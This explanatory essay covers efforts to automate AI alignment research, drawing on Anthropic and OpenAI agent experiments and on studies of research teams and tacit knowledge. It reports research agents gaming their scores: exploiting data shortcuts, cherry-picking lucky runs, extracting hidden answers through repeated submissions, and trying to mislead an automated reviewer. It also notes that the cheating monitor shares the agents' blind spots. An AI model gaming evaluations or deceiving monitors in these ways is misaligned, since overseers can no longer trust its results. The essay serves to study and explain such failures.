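# What studies of research teams suggest about automating AI alignment research

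## What does it mean to automate alignment research, and why study human research teams?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking whether they do. Checking takes up much of the work because training can produce behaviour that developers don't expect. They train a language model on very large amounts of text and then on feedback about its answers, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Researchers look for failures such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to break its own rules).

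Until recently, people did nearly all alignment research. Some AI developers now want to hand a growing share of it to AI agents, which are AI models that work through many steps on their own, using tools such as code, search and computing clusters. An automated alignment researcher is an agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human direction. How feasible this is depends on what the work involves, and even one small project includes most of its parts.

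### One project in seven stages

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model deceives its users, so it tests the model on programming tasks that have no solution. The model can admit failure or pretend to have succeeded.

1. Choosing the question. The team could have studied sycophancy, or deception in medical advice. It picks false reports about finished work because users increasingly accept such reports without looking. Nobody can prove that this was the best use of the team's month.
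2. Making it precise. "Deceive" has to become something countable. A model that wrongly takes its program to work has made a mistake, which is different from reporting success after the tests have visibly failed. The team decides to count cases where the log shows a failed test and the final message claims a pass. This count is a proxy: something measurable that stands in for the property people care about.
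3. Designing the experiment. The team writes the tasks, adds solvable ones for comparison, and decides whether the instructions should say that giving up is allowed. Small slips can spoil everything here. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, imagine a research agent that names its test file "scheming_test.py" and so gives the test away to the model under study.
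4. Running it. Someone writes the code, starts the model on some thousands of tasks, repairs what crashes and collects the logs.
5. Interpreting it. Say the model lies about having finished in 29% of runs. The figure is a real one, which OpenAI published for its model GPT-5.5 on impossible coding tasks, and which Bowkis and colleagues cite. It does not follow that the model lies in 29% of ordinary conversations. The cause might be a habit of ending every job with a cheerful summary, or something closer to a strategy, and the two call for different remedies.
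6. Checking it. A colleague reads a sample of the raw logs, reruns the experiment with reworded instructions, tries another scoring method and hunts for bugs. The aim is to establish that the number is correct and that it means what the team takes it to mean.
7. Combining it with other evidence. The result joins audits, studies of the model's internal workings and other tests in a judgment about whether the model is safe to release.

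Real projects loop back through these stages, and interpreting results in particular tends to send people back to the design. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) describes a case from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Researchers there had seen early signs of evaluation awareness, which means that models recognise they are being tested. This makes good behaviour in a test hard to interpret. For Claude Opus 4.5, the researchers traced much of the effect to one training dataset and removed that dataset. The finished model showed both less awareness and less misbehaviour, so Leike concludes that awareness had played a fairly minor part in the measured progress. That inference is reasonable, but it required judgment that a script could not have supplied.

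Bowkis and colleagues define the last stage more exactly. It produces what they call an overall safety assessment, a calibrated estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. A scheming model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. "Calibrated" means that about 95% of the models given a 95% chance of being safe should turn out to be safe. Ten studies suggesting that a model is safe justify high confidence if they are independent, but far less if they all rest on the same unproven assumption about how models work.

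### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The stages differ in how easy it is to tell good work from bad. Bowkis and colleagues adopt a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks that Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, drew in a 2024 essay. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result, as they do about what a research paper implies.

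People can supervise machines on some fuzzy tasks. They can tell at a glance whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, though they would struggle to write down the rule they use. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgment on it is also systematically flawed. In their example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, without evidence for it, and gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

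In the deception project, running the experiment is the crispest stage. Choosing the question, interpreting the result and combining it with other evidence are fuzzy. Design and checking are partly crisp and partly fuzzy, since it is clear whether a rerun reproduces a number, but there is no reference answer for which rerun would be most informative. Even work that looks crisp involves small judgments. An agent that probes a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation, how to interpret an ambiguous transcript and what to include in the summary.

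Alignment research involves more fuzzy tasks than research on making models more capable. A capabilities researcher trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. The equivalent test for alignment would be whether a model does harm once people rely on it, but nobody can responsibly release a dangerous system to find out. Researchers therefore use proxies, and judging how informative a proxy is is also a fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues argue from this that automated alignment research could accumulate errors that reviewers miss, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

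### Three types of work

The work can also be divided by purpose. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026), published in November by the research organisation Forethought, separates empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once there is a notion of what to aim for. Conceptual research tries to improve that notion, and includes working out how to measure it. Direct alignment work makes a particular system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data or supervising it during training. Cotton-Barratt compares the difference between empirical and direct work to that between science and engineering. In the example, measuring how often the model lies about its code is science, and retraining it until it tells the truth is engineering.

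Surprisingly, Cotton-Barratt classifies benchmark design as conceptual research, although in current practice the same people design a metric and run the experiments on it. He grants that the metric is often the hardest part, but he separates the two because he expects running experiments to become automatable first. Running alignment experiments takes nearly the same skills as running capabilities experiments, so general AI progress should automate it without special effort. Conceptual research offers little verifiable signal of progress to train an agent on. If he is right, there will be a period when agents can raise almost any alignment score but people still have to decide which scores are worth raising. In the seven stages, the work is conceptual through making the question precise, becomes experimental when the experiment is designed, and is conceptual again when the evidence has to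 be combined into a verdict on safety.

### Where the plan comes from

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) is the best-known early version of the plan. In it, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, announced a team that would try to work out within four years how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI pledged the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Existing training techniques depend on people judging a model's output, which they will not be able to do for systems much smarter than themselves. The team therefore proposed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it at great scale, and have it work on aligning superintelligence. To make sure the automated researcher was trustworthy, they planned to use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, search automatically for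 problematic behaviour, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their methods caught them.

In an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said he expected to automate alignment research one type of task at a time across the whole team, rather than replace one employee at a time, until machines did 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. He divided the tasks into two groups. The first was ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results, which he thought the field would automate anyway. The second was questions specific to alignment, including which experiments to run, and his team's job would be to automate that work. Cotton-Barratt made a similar distinction three years later.

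Leike suggested that agents could do small, self-contained tasks, such as reading some results and proposing a next step, without pursuing any long-term goal. Filan objected that a good next step depends on the whole strategy. Leike answered that people could write the broader goals into the agent's instructions and then judge whether the proposed direction looked better than anything they would have come up with. This works to the extent that people recognise a good research direction when they see one, which is the kind of fuzzy judgment that may go wrong.

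The two main reasons to attempt the plan despite such doubts are supply and speed. On supply, Leike told Filan that recruiting AI scales better than recruiting people because "all you need to do is buy more GPUs", the chips that run AI models. On speed, Carlsmith (2025) worries in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that fast AI labour could drive capabilities forward while safety work still depends on "slow, scarce humans". Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) similarly argues that automation should let safety research keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

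OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024. Leike joined Anthropic that month, according to MDWiki's *Jan Leike*. Both companies now pursue versions of the plan, though Anthropic's target has become more modest in one respect. Leike writes that researchers don't need to align a superintelligence themselves; they need a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme have already had agents train models to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception.

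OpenAI has made automating alignment research part of a broader goal. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that such a system could do alignment research too. The word "intern" is apt, given the OpenAI figures that Udinmwen (2026) reported in November in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. According to those figures, agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help.

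By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were putting in 3.1 working days for every human working day, according to *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, a Chinese news report on the company's data (Long Yue, 龙玥, 2026). High-level planning, such as deciding what to do or whether to continue, made up only a small part of the agents' output. That share is a crude measure of their role in planning, since a decision takes fewer words than a program and researchers may prefer to keep the decisions for themselves. Still, it fits the company's own account, in which people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

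### What human research teams can add

Running very many automated researchers also means organising them. Leike talked to Filan about "millions of virtual human equivalents" whose work nobody could read in full. They would have to learn how to do research, divide the problem, avoid all pursuing the same idea, and combine their results into something a person can rely on. Human scientists have long faced these problems, and other scholars have studied how they cope.

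The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, have reviewed that research twice. The second review, *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025), defines team science as "collaborative, interdependent research conducted by more than one individual". The science of team science studies how such groups work and what makes them effective. It borrows a distinction between taskwork and teamwork. Taskwork is the research itself, such as experimental design, data collection and statistics. Teamwork is what members do to work together, such as explaining complicated ideas, coordinating their work and knowing who is good at what. Most tests of AI agents measure taskwork, so an agent could do very well on them even if a thousand such agents would work poorly together as a laboratory.

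The first review, *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science*, appeared in 2015. According to the National Academies' later summary, its committee identified features that make research teams hard to run, including members with very different backgrounds, the need to integrate deep knowledge from several fields, shifting membership, large size, geographic distance, subgroups with diverging goals, and highly interdependent tasks. Such lists are presented more confidently than the evidence justifies. The National Academies acknowledge that there are few medium-sized or large studies of science teams, and much of the evidence they cite is qualitative or comes from other kinds of teams, such as those in business and health care.

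Whether a finding about people also applies to AI agents depends on what causes it. If the cause lies in the task, the finding should hold for AI agents too. It may not hold for them if it comes from a human limit, such as slow reading, fatigue, the need for a career or the impossibility of copying a person.

Task interdependence is a cause of the first kind. The National Academies note that closely connected tasks require close coordination. In the deception project, changing what counts as a lie means changing the test situations, the scoring and the analysis, so whoever is doing those jobs has to hear about the change in time. Faster workers would still need this information, though they may pass it on more quickly.

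Promotion rules are an example of the second kind of cause. The National Academies observe that junior academics may avoid interdisciplinary research if universities give them no credit for publishing outside their own field or for being one of many investigators on a large grant. AI agents don't need tenure, so this reason for avoiding collaboration doesn't apply to them.

The test is not mechanical, because agents have pressures and limits of their own that can produce the same effect without the human cause. An agent has no career, but its developers may have trained it to win the approval of human judges, which can also pull research away from the truth. Developers can copy an agent freely, but the copies share training and data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues count both problems among their reasons for expecting errors in automated research to be harder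 to catch than errors in human research.

The other complication is that researchers often do not know what causes the effects they find in teams. The National Academies list the difficulty of isolating variables in a team among the field's standing problems, and many effects probably have several causes. For example, distance hampers human teams partly through time zones and missed corridor conversations, which agents do not have, and partly because people in different places lack a shared understanding of the project. Agents working in separate sessions can lack that too.

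## What alignment research have AI agents already done?

In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments in which AI agents did alignment research with little human direction. In April the agents looked for better ways to train a strong model when only a weaker model can supervise it. In August they trained models to do better on tests of ten known alignment failures. The agents beat a human baseline both times, but neither comparison was on equal terms. People had also prepared both problems so that a computer could score every attempt.

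### Learning from a weaker teacher

The April experiment studied a small-scale stand-in for the problem the Superalignment team set out to solve, which is how to supervise models much more capable than people. Researchers can study this now by using a small model in place of the people. The small model (the weak teacher) labels a set of examples, and a larger model (the strong student) trains on those labels. A student that only imitates its teacher will learn the teacher's mistakes. But the student often has relevant knowledge from its earlier training, and even faulty labels may be enough to get it to use that knowledge. Weak-to-strong supervision means training the student to perform as close as possible to the level it would have reached with correct labels.

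Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the same student reaches after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A method that brings the student to 70% using only the teacher's labels has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a negative PGR means it did worse.

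The teacher model had half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the student had four billion, both small enough that a training run took less than two hours. The models' main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it could write code and train models, and each could read the others' findings. The correct labels stayed on a separate server, which scored the predictions agents sent. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. In the example above, the human result would correspond to 64.6% of questions right and the agents' result to 79.4%. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per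 agent-hour.

Most of the agents' ideas were simple enough for a person to follow. One method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong, based on the teacher's confidence and whether the student's first prediction agreed. It trained the student on the corrected labels, used the improved student to estimate the errors again, and repeated the process. A stranger method, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted how the student already grouped examples internally. Wen and colleagues had expected several of the successful directions to fail. They spent much less time understanding and verifying the solutions than inventing them would have taken.

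The gap between 0.97 and 0.23 overstates the agents' advantage. The two authors tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours. The agents could also submit to the scoring server as often as they liked. With enough attempts, some methods will score well on a particular set of test questions partly by luck. A search that keeps the best scores will select those methods, so results on data not used in the search are more informative.

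### Moving the methods elsewhere

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods from the chat task to mathematics and coding, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They allowed changes to settings such as the learning rate but not to the methods themselves. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about double the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on coding. It relied heavily on the student's first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

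A trial on a production model went less well. The researchers applied an agent-discovered method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training infrastructure and a dataset of preferences about helpful answers. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls the method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the error-estimating method with a PGR of 0.78, so the trial did not test the method that reached 0.97.

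Wen and colleagues traced the failure to the model's first guesses, which were too weakly held to correct any labels. They suspect their prompting was at fault, since they only asked the model to choose between A and B and never let it reason first. They may be right, but testing this would take another experiment. For now, the evidence supports their more general warning that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

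### Gaming the score

The agents also engaged in reward hacking, which means raising a score by methods that defeat its purpose. Wen and colleagues describe four kinds:

- Shortcuts in the data. On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and ignored the teacher altogether. On coding, where several language models had written the solutions, an agent worked out how to group the solutions by author and which groups were more often right.
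- Picking lucky runs. Training involves random choices, so the same method gives slightly different scores each time. Agents trained many versions and kept the one that did best on the test. In an extreme case, an agent used the luckiest model to train the next generation and then repeated the process.
- Extracting the answers. An agent could change one prediction, leave the others alone and submit again. If the PGR rose, the new answer was right. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about.
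- Running the code. When the student was supposed to judge whether a program worked, agents wrote tests and ran the program, so neither the teacher nor the student had to judge anything.

Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. None of the authors had predicted the tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of research. With any looser limit, the agents budgeted their submissions and carried on.

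The researchers had also set aside test questions that were harder or came from a different source, to catch methods that fitted the training data too closely. This didn't reliably expose the shortcuts, because some patterns in the mathematics and coding data also held for the harder questions. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing every discovered method on entirely new datasets.

### Ten alignment failures

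In August, Chen and colleagues moved from one research problem to ten kinds of misbehaviour. For each kind, people chose several public benchmarks for the agents to improve scores on, and kept another test hidden to see whether the improvement carried over to a new setting.

| Failure | Behaviour that the tests penalise | Setting of the hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | New questions with repeated pushback |
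| Jailbreaks | Answering a harmful request wrapped in a trick prompt | An unseen family of jailbreaks |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions planted in a document or tool output | An agent working with tools |
| Power seeking | Covertly acquiring resources or causing harm for needless advantage | Unseen text-based games |
| Deception | Stating under pressure what the model privately knows to be false | New incentives to deceive |
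| Hallucination | Making claims that the source does not support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | Two-person scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information inappropriately | Cases under European data protection law |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for what the user wants | Text adventures that set reward against ethics |
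| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

The score resembles PGR, except that the ceiling is a perfect result on the benchmark. If a model improves from 40% to 85% with training, it has gained 45 of the 60 missing points and closed 75% of the safety gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this score over three to five benchmarks. The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product, so a method had to help on every benchmark to score above zero. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero.

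Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the literature and earlier results, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any of its results. It then trained a small model (roughly two to seven billion parameters) for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model. They also had to hand in a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they could not extract answers one at a time, as the April agents had.

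Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the safety gap, depending on the failure. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden tests for all ten failures. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also tested the models with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length.

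How well a fix generalised depended on the choice of benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues had a team work on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on another prompt-injection benchmark in the suite and −11.9% on a third, where the training had made the model worse. They repeated the test with three teams working on jailbreaks, each scored on a different benchmark. Every team improved its score on its own benchmark, but the average change on benchmarks it had not seen was close to zero.

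Even when methods were scored on several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean better behaviour. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues ran Petri audits on four methods each, taken from different places in the ranking. Petri uses a ten-point scale on which lower is safer. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, compared with 2.5 after training with a mid-ranked method and 2.1 with the winner. For deception, the winner did no better than the mid-ranked method. These are too few methods to establish a rule, but much of the agents' later progress on the leaderboard may have had little effect on behaviour.

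The claim that the fixes preserved the models' other abilities also needs qualifying. The researchers rejected a method if it caused a statistically clear drop in general knowledge, school mathematics or instruction-following. But they used only 200 instruction-following prompts, so a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points might not have been statistically clear. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability stayed the same.

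### The comparison with 28 researchers

For the human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to write down a training method, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average.

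The researchers never found out how their ideas performed, so they could not correct a bad setting or drop an approach that didn't work. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which also biases it upwards through luck. A fairer test would compare the human proposals with the agents' first attempts, or give the researchers the same GPU and the same two days. Chen and colleagues themselves take the result as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison. People would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would find promising methods, and people would refine them.

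On deception, the size of the agents' lead over humans depends heavily on which figures are compared. In Anthropic's summary, agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the human proposals closed 20%. But the 85% counts only the best method from each run, while the 20% is an average over six researchers. The agents' best method outperformed the best human proposal by only 20%.

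Those two proposals were also very similar. Both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question, using its own honest answers as the target. The human proposal focused on prompts where the model gave in. The agent's proposal used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement in them was true or false, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything the user said.

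Chen and colleagues then tested whether starting from a human idea helped. They compared 30 runs that each began with one of the researchers' proposals with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups reached similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. All the agents already had human ideas to draw on, because every run began with a review of published research, most of it written by people. One more idea from an experienced researcher added nothing measurable to what the agents could find in that literature, on problems where they could quickly test what they found.

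### Larger models and a 60-hour trial

In two further runs, twelve agents spent a week training a much larger model, with 32 billion parameters in one run and 72 billion in the other. They tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, as scored by Petri, and both models improved on all ten. The easiest way to make a model look safer was to have it refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The researchers had anticipated this and rejected any model that refused harmless requests measurably more often than before. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted attempt scored 21.6, while the highest-scoring attempt reached 48.0 but failed the refusal check. Without that check, the agents would have ended up with a less useful model that only looked more successful.

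Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to the long-term plan of having a model align its stronger successor. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, saved partway through training, that had received some alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual procedure. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

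This result is promising but has several limits. The two models were close in ability, with scores of 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general capability. Petri, which was an independent check in the main experiment, here supplied the score that the agent was trying to raise. Anthropic calls the winning solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but the trial measured only ten failures. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

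### Cheating in the August experiment

After the main runs, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning. It found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight an agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved its plans. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, and none became a reported result.

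The 2.4% includes only the cheating the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this was most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. But the monitor ran on the same model as the agents and may share their blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring or cherry-pick its results.

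### Work elsewhere

Outside these experiments, researchers have been building agents for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent explain features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a language. The agent proposed competing explanations and wrote prompts to test them. Its explanations were better than those from a model that labelled each feature in a single attempt. The agent also discovered features relevant to safety.

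The system in *Mechanist* (2026) covers more of the research process. One agent generates hypotheses, and another turns them into experiments using a library of 32 interpretability methods. People supply the research objective and can guide later rounds.

These agents' success is harder to judge because interpretability has no equivalent of PGR. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared an agent's explanations with published human analyses of six problems. The two seemed to agree, but closer examination showed that this agreement was a poor measure of the agent's performance. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) found that agents could design comparisons to rule out false leads but frequently misinterpreted the measurements. Current tools for examining a model's internals give interpretability agents no clear advantage, according to the survey *Understanding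 AI from the Inside* (2026).

OpenAI uses agents across its research, and its published figures do not separate alignment from the rest. Over six months, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) reports experiments on using agents to create benchmarks, a step that people had done for Anthropic's agents. People still played a pivotal part, especially in coming up with ideas, and current agents were not good enough at locating reward hacks.

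### Which stages the agents carried out

Anthropic's agents did the fourth of the deception project's seven stages, running the experiment, almost entirely by themselves. They wrote the code, trained the models, fixed failures and kept records. They also did a good deal of the third and fifth stages, design and interpretation, within the limits of the problem. The April agents often tested an idea with little compute before running full training, and they did this better when nobody prescribed a workflow. They read training logs to find out why a method had failed and decided what to try next. People still had to work out what the results meant outside the experiment, as they did when the method failed on Claude Sonnet 4.

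People did the first two stages, choosing the question and making it precise. Anthropic picked weak-to-strong supervision because it has a single, objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack. For the August study, researchers inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark to check that the answers were correct and that the benchmark provoked the behaviour it was meant to test. They also chose models with plenty of room to improve.

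People and AI monitors shared the sixth stage, checking. The monitors read the agents' code and transcripts, while people decided what counted as cheating, hid the final tests and set the limits on refusals and lost ability. People also had to try to anticipate shortcuts before the agents started. In April, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty so that an agent could not predict whether a program was correct from its difficulty alone. The agents still found shortcuts that nobody had foreseen.

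Neither experiment included the seventh stage, judging from all the evidence whether a model is safe to release. A model can close 96% of the gap on one set of benchmarks and still fail in a way that is too new or too rare for anyone to have written a benchmark for it.

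## Can research skill be learned from written records alone?

Every run in Anthropic's August experiment began with agents reading published research. Trainee scientists also read, but they spend years working alongside experienced scientists too, and several sociologists and historians have argued that reading cannot replace this. If they are right, an agent that learned mostly from text may lack skills that it could not gain by reading more.

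The physical chemist Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) writes that he can know how to ride a bicycle or swim without being able to say how he keeps his balance or stays afloat. His best-known statement of the idea, from a later book quoted in infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, is that "we can know more than we can tell".

Harry Collins, a British sociologist who began studying physicists in the early 1970s, extended the point to abstract work. A teacher can tell a pupil to change a term's sign when moving it to the other side of an equation, but no teacher explains that *x* means the same thing in chalk as in ink, though anyone who can do algebra knows it. Collins concludes in *The TEA Set* (1974) that every kind of knowledge depends partly on unstated rules, some of which may be impossible to state.

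In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) defines tacit knowledge more practically, as what scientists can pass on through personal contact but have not put, or cannot put, into words, diagrams or formulas. The difference between "have not" and "cannot" matters for AI because knowledge that nobody has written down could enter an agent's training data once someone records it, whereas knowledge that nobody can write down would have to reach the agent in some other way.

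### Building a laser from published papers

Gas lasers of the late 1960s ran at low pressure, because an electric discharge through denser gas tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory got one working at atmospheric pressure in 1968, but official secrecy delayed the announcement until early 1970. The device, known as the TEA laser, was neither large nor very expensive. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

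In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members, and later those of the North American laboratories that had helped them. Several people he met had tried to build one from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, but nobody had succeeded. Every laboratory that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that had a working laser. The helper also had to have built a laser. Interviewees described two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made one work, and both failed.

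The experts themselves often didn't know which details mattered. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations could not overcome the difficulties. But a British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly from templates and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimates that collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

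Some of the gaps in the record were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that its authors did the work, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. British universities saw each other as competitors, and their scientists would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing.

The study therefore mixes knowledge that people could not express with knowledge they preferred not to share. It also has no comparison group of equally capable builders who worked only from the literature. Half of the twelve links that Collins traced between laboratories grew out of earlier exchanges of information, so a laboratory with good contacts may also have had more experience to start with. Many attempts still failed after a visit and led to more visits and phone calls.

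### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

The sapphire case took much longer. The quality factor, or Q, of a crystal describes how long it rings after it is struck. Physicists wanted a high-Q material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, and a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. For about 20 years, no laboratory outside Moscow got above roughly 50 million.

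Collins followed a group at Glasgow University that finally did. In the summer of 1998, some of its members spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow physicists then spent three weeks on their own trying 20 ways of hanging a crystal that Checkhov had left them, and never got above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and told them the crystal was not as good as he had said, which they believed. In June 1999, after another week with Checkhov and a new crystal, they measured more than 100 million. One of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

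The experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, makes it ring, and times how fast the vibration dies away. Any friction at the thread shortens the ringing. Checkhov used fine silk where the Glasgow group had used steel piano wire. He kept the thread very short and greased it, sometimes by running it across the bridge of his nose. On exploratory runs he pumped out less air, which halved the pumping time. He was also far more patient, making tiny adjustments for days where the Glasgow physicists had tended to accept a value after a morning of consistent readings.

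Parts of this were already in print. The Moscow group's book recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread met the crystal, but there is no good vocabulary for how much fat to use. The book also contained a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but readers could easily take it as schematic and had no way to tell that the thread's length mattered.

It was possible to get a high reading without personal contact. An Australian group briefly reported an independent replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire, and an American group seems to have measured high Qs in glass by an entirely different method. Contact may therefore have shortened Glasgow's search rather than made success possible. It also kept the search going, because researchers will persist through months of failure only if they believe the original result. The week in Moscow had convinced the Glasgow group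 before its members had seen a high reading.

### Bombs and diagrams

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if the current weapons designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would, in an important sense, be uninvented. They argue that anyone who wanted the weapons back would have to repeat something like the original invention.

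Much of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence comes from attempts to copy the first plutonium bomb, which they describe in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In June 1945, the Los Alamos physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but they needed four years to copy what the Americans had developed from scratch in slightly less time. Britain also took longer than the Americans. Decades later, American designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but they told MacKenzie and Spinardi that these did not replace human judgment. Only a few dozen people in the United States had full experience of the work.

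The dates give the theory some support, but the comparison is crude. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, which would have taken a long time even with perfect instructions. The British delay fits the theory poorly, because several British scientists had worked on the original bomb and could pass on what they knew in person.

An American experiment suggests the opposite. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They apparently succeeded, as the blog Nintil notes in an essay on tacit knowledge, though they only had to design the bomb, not build it.

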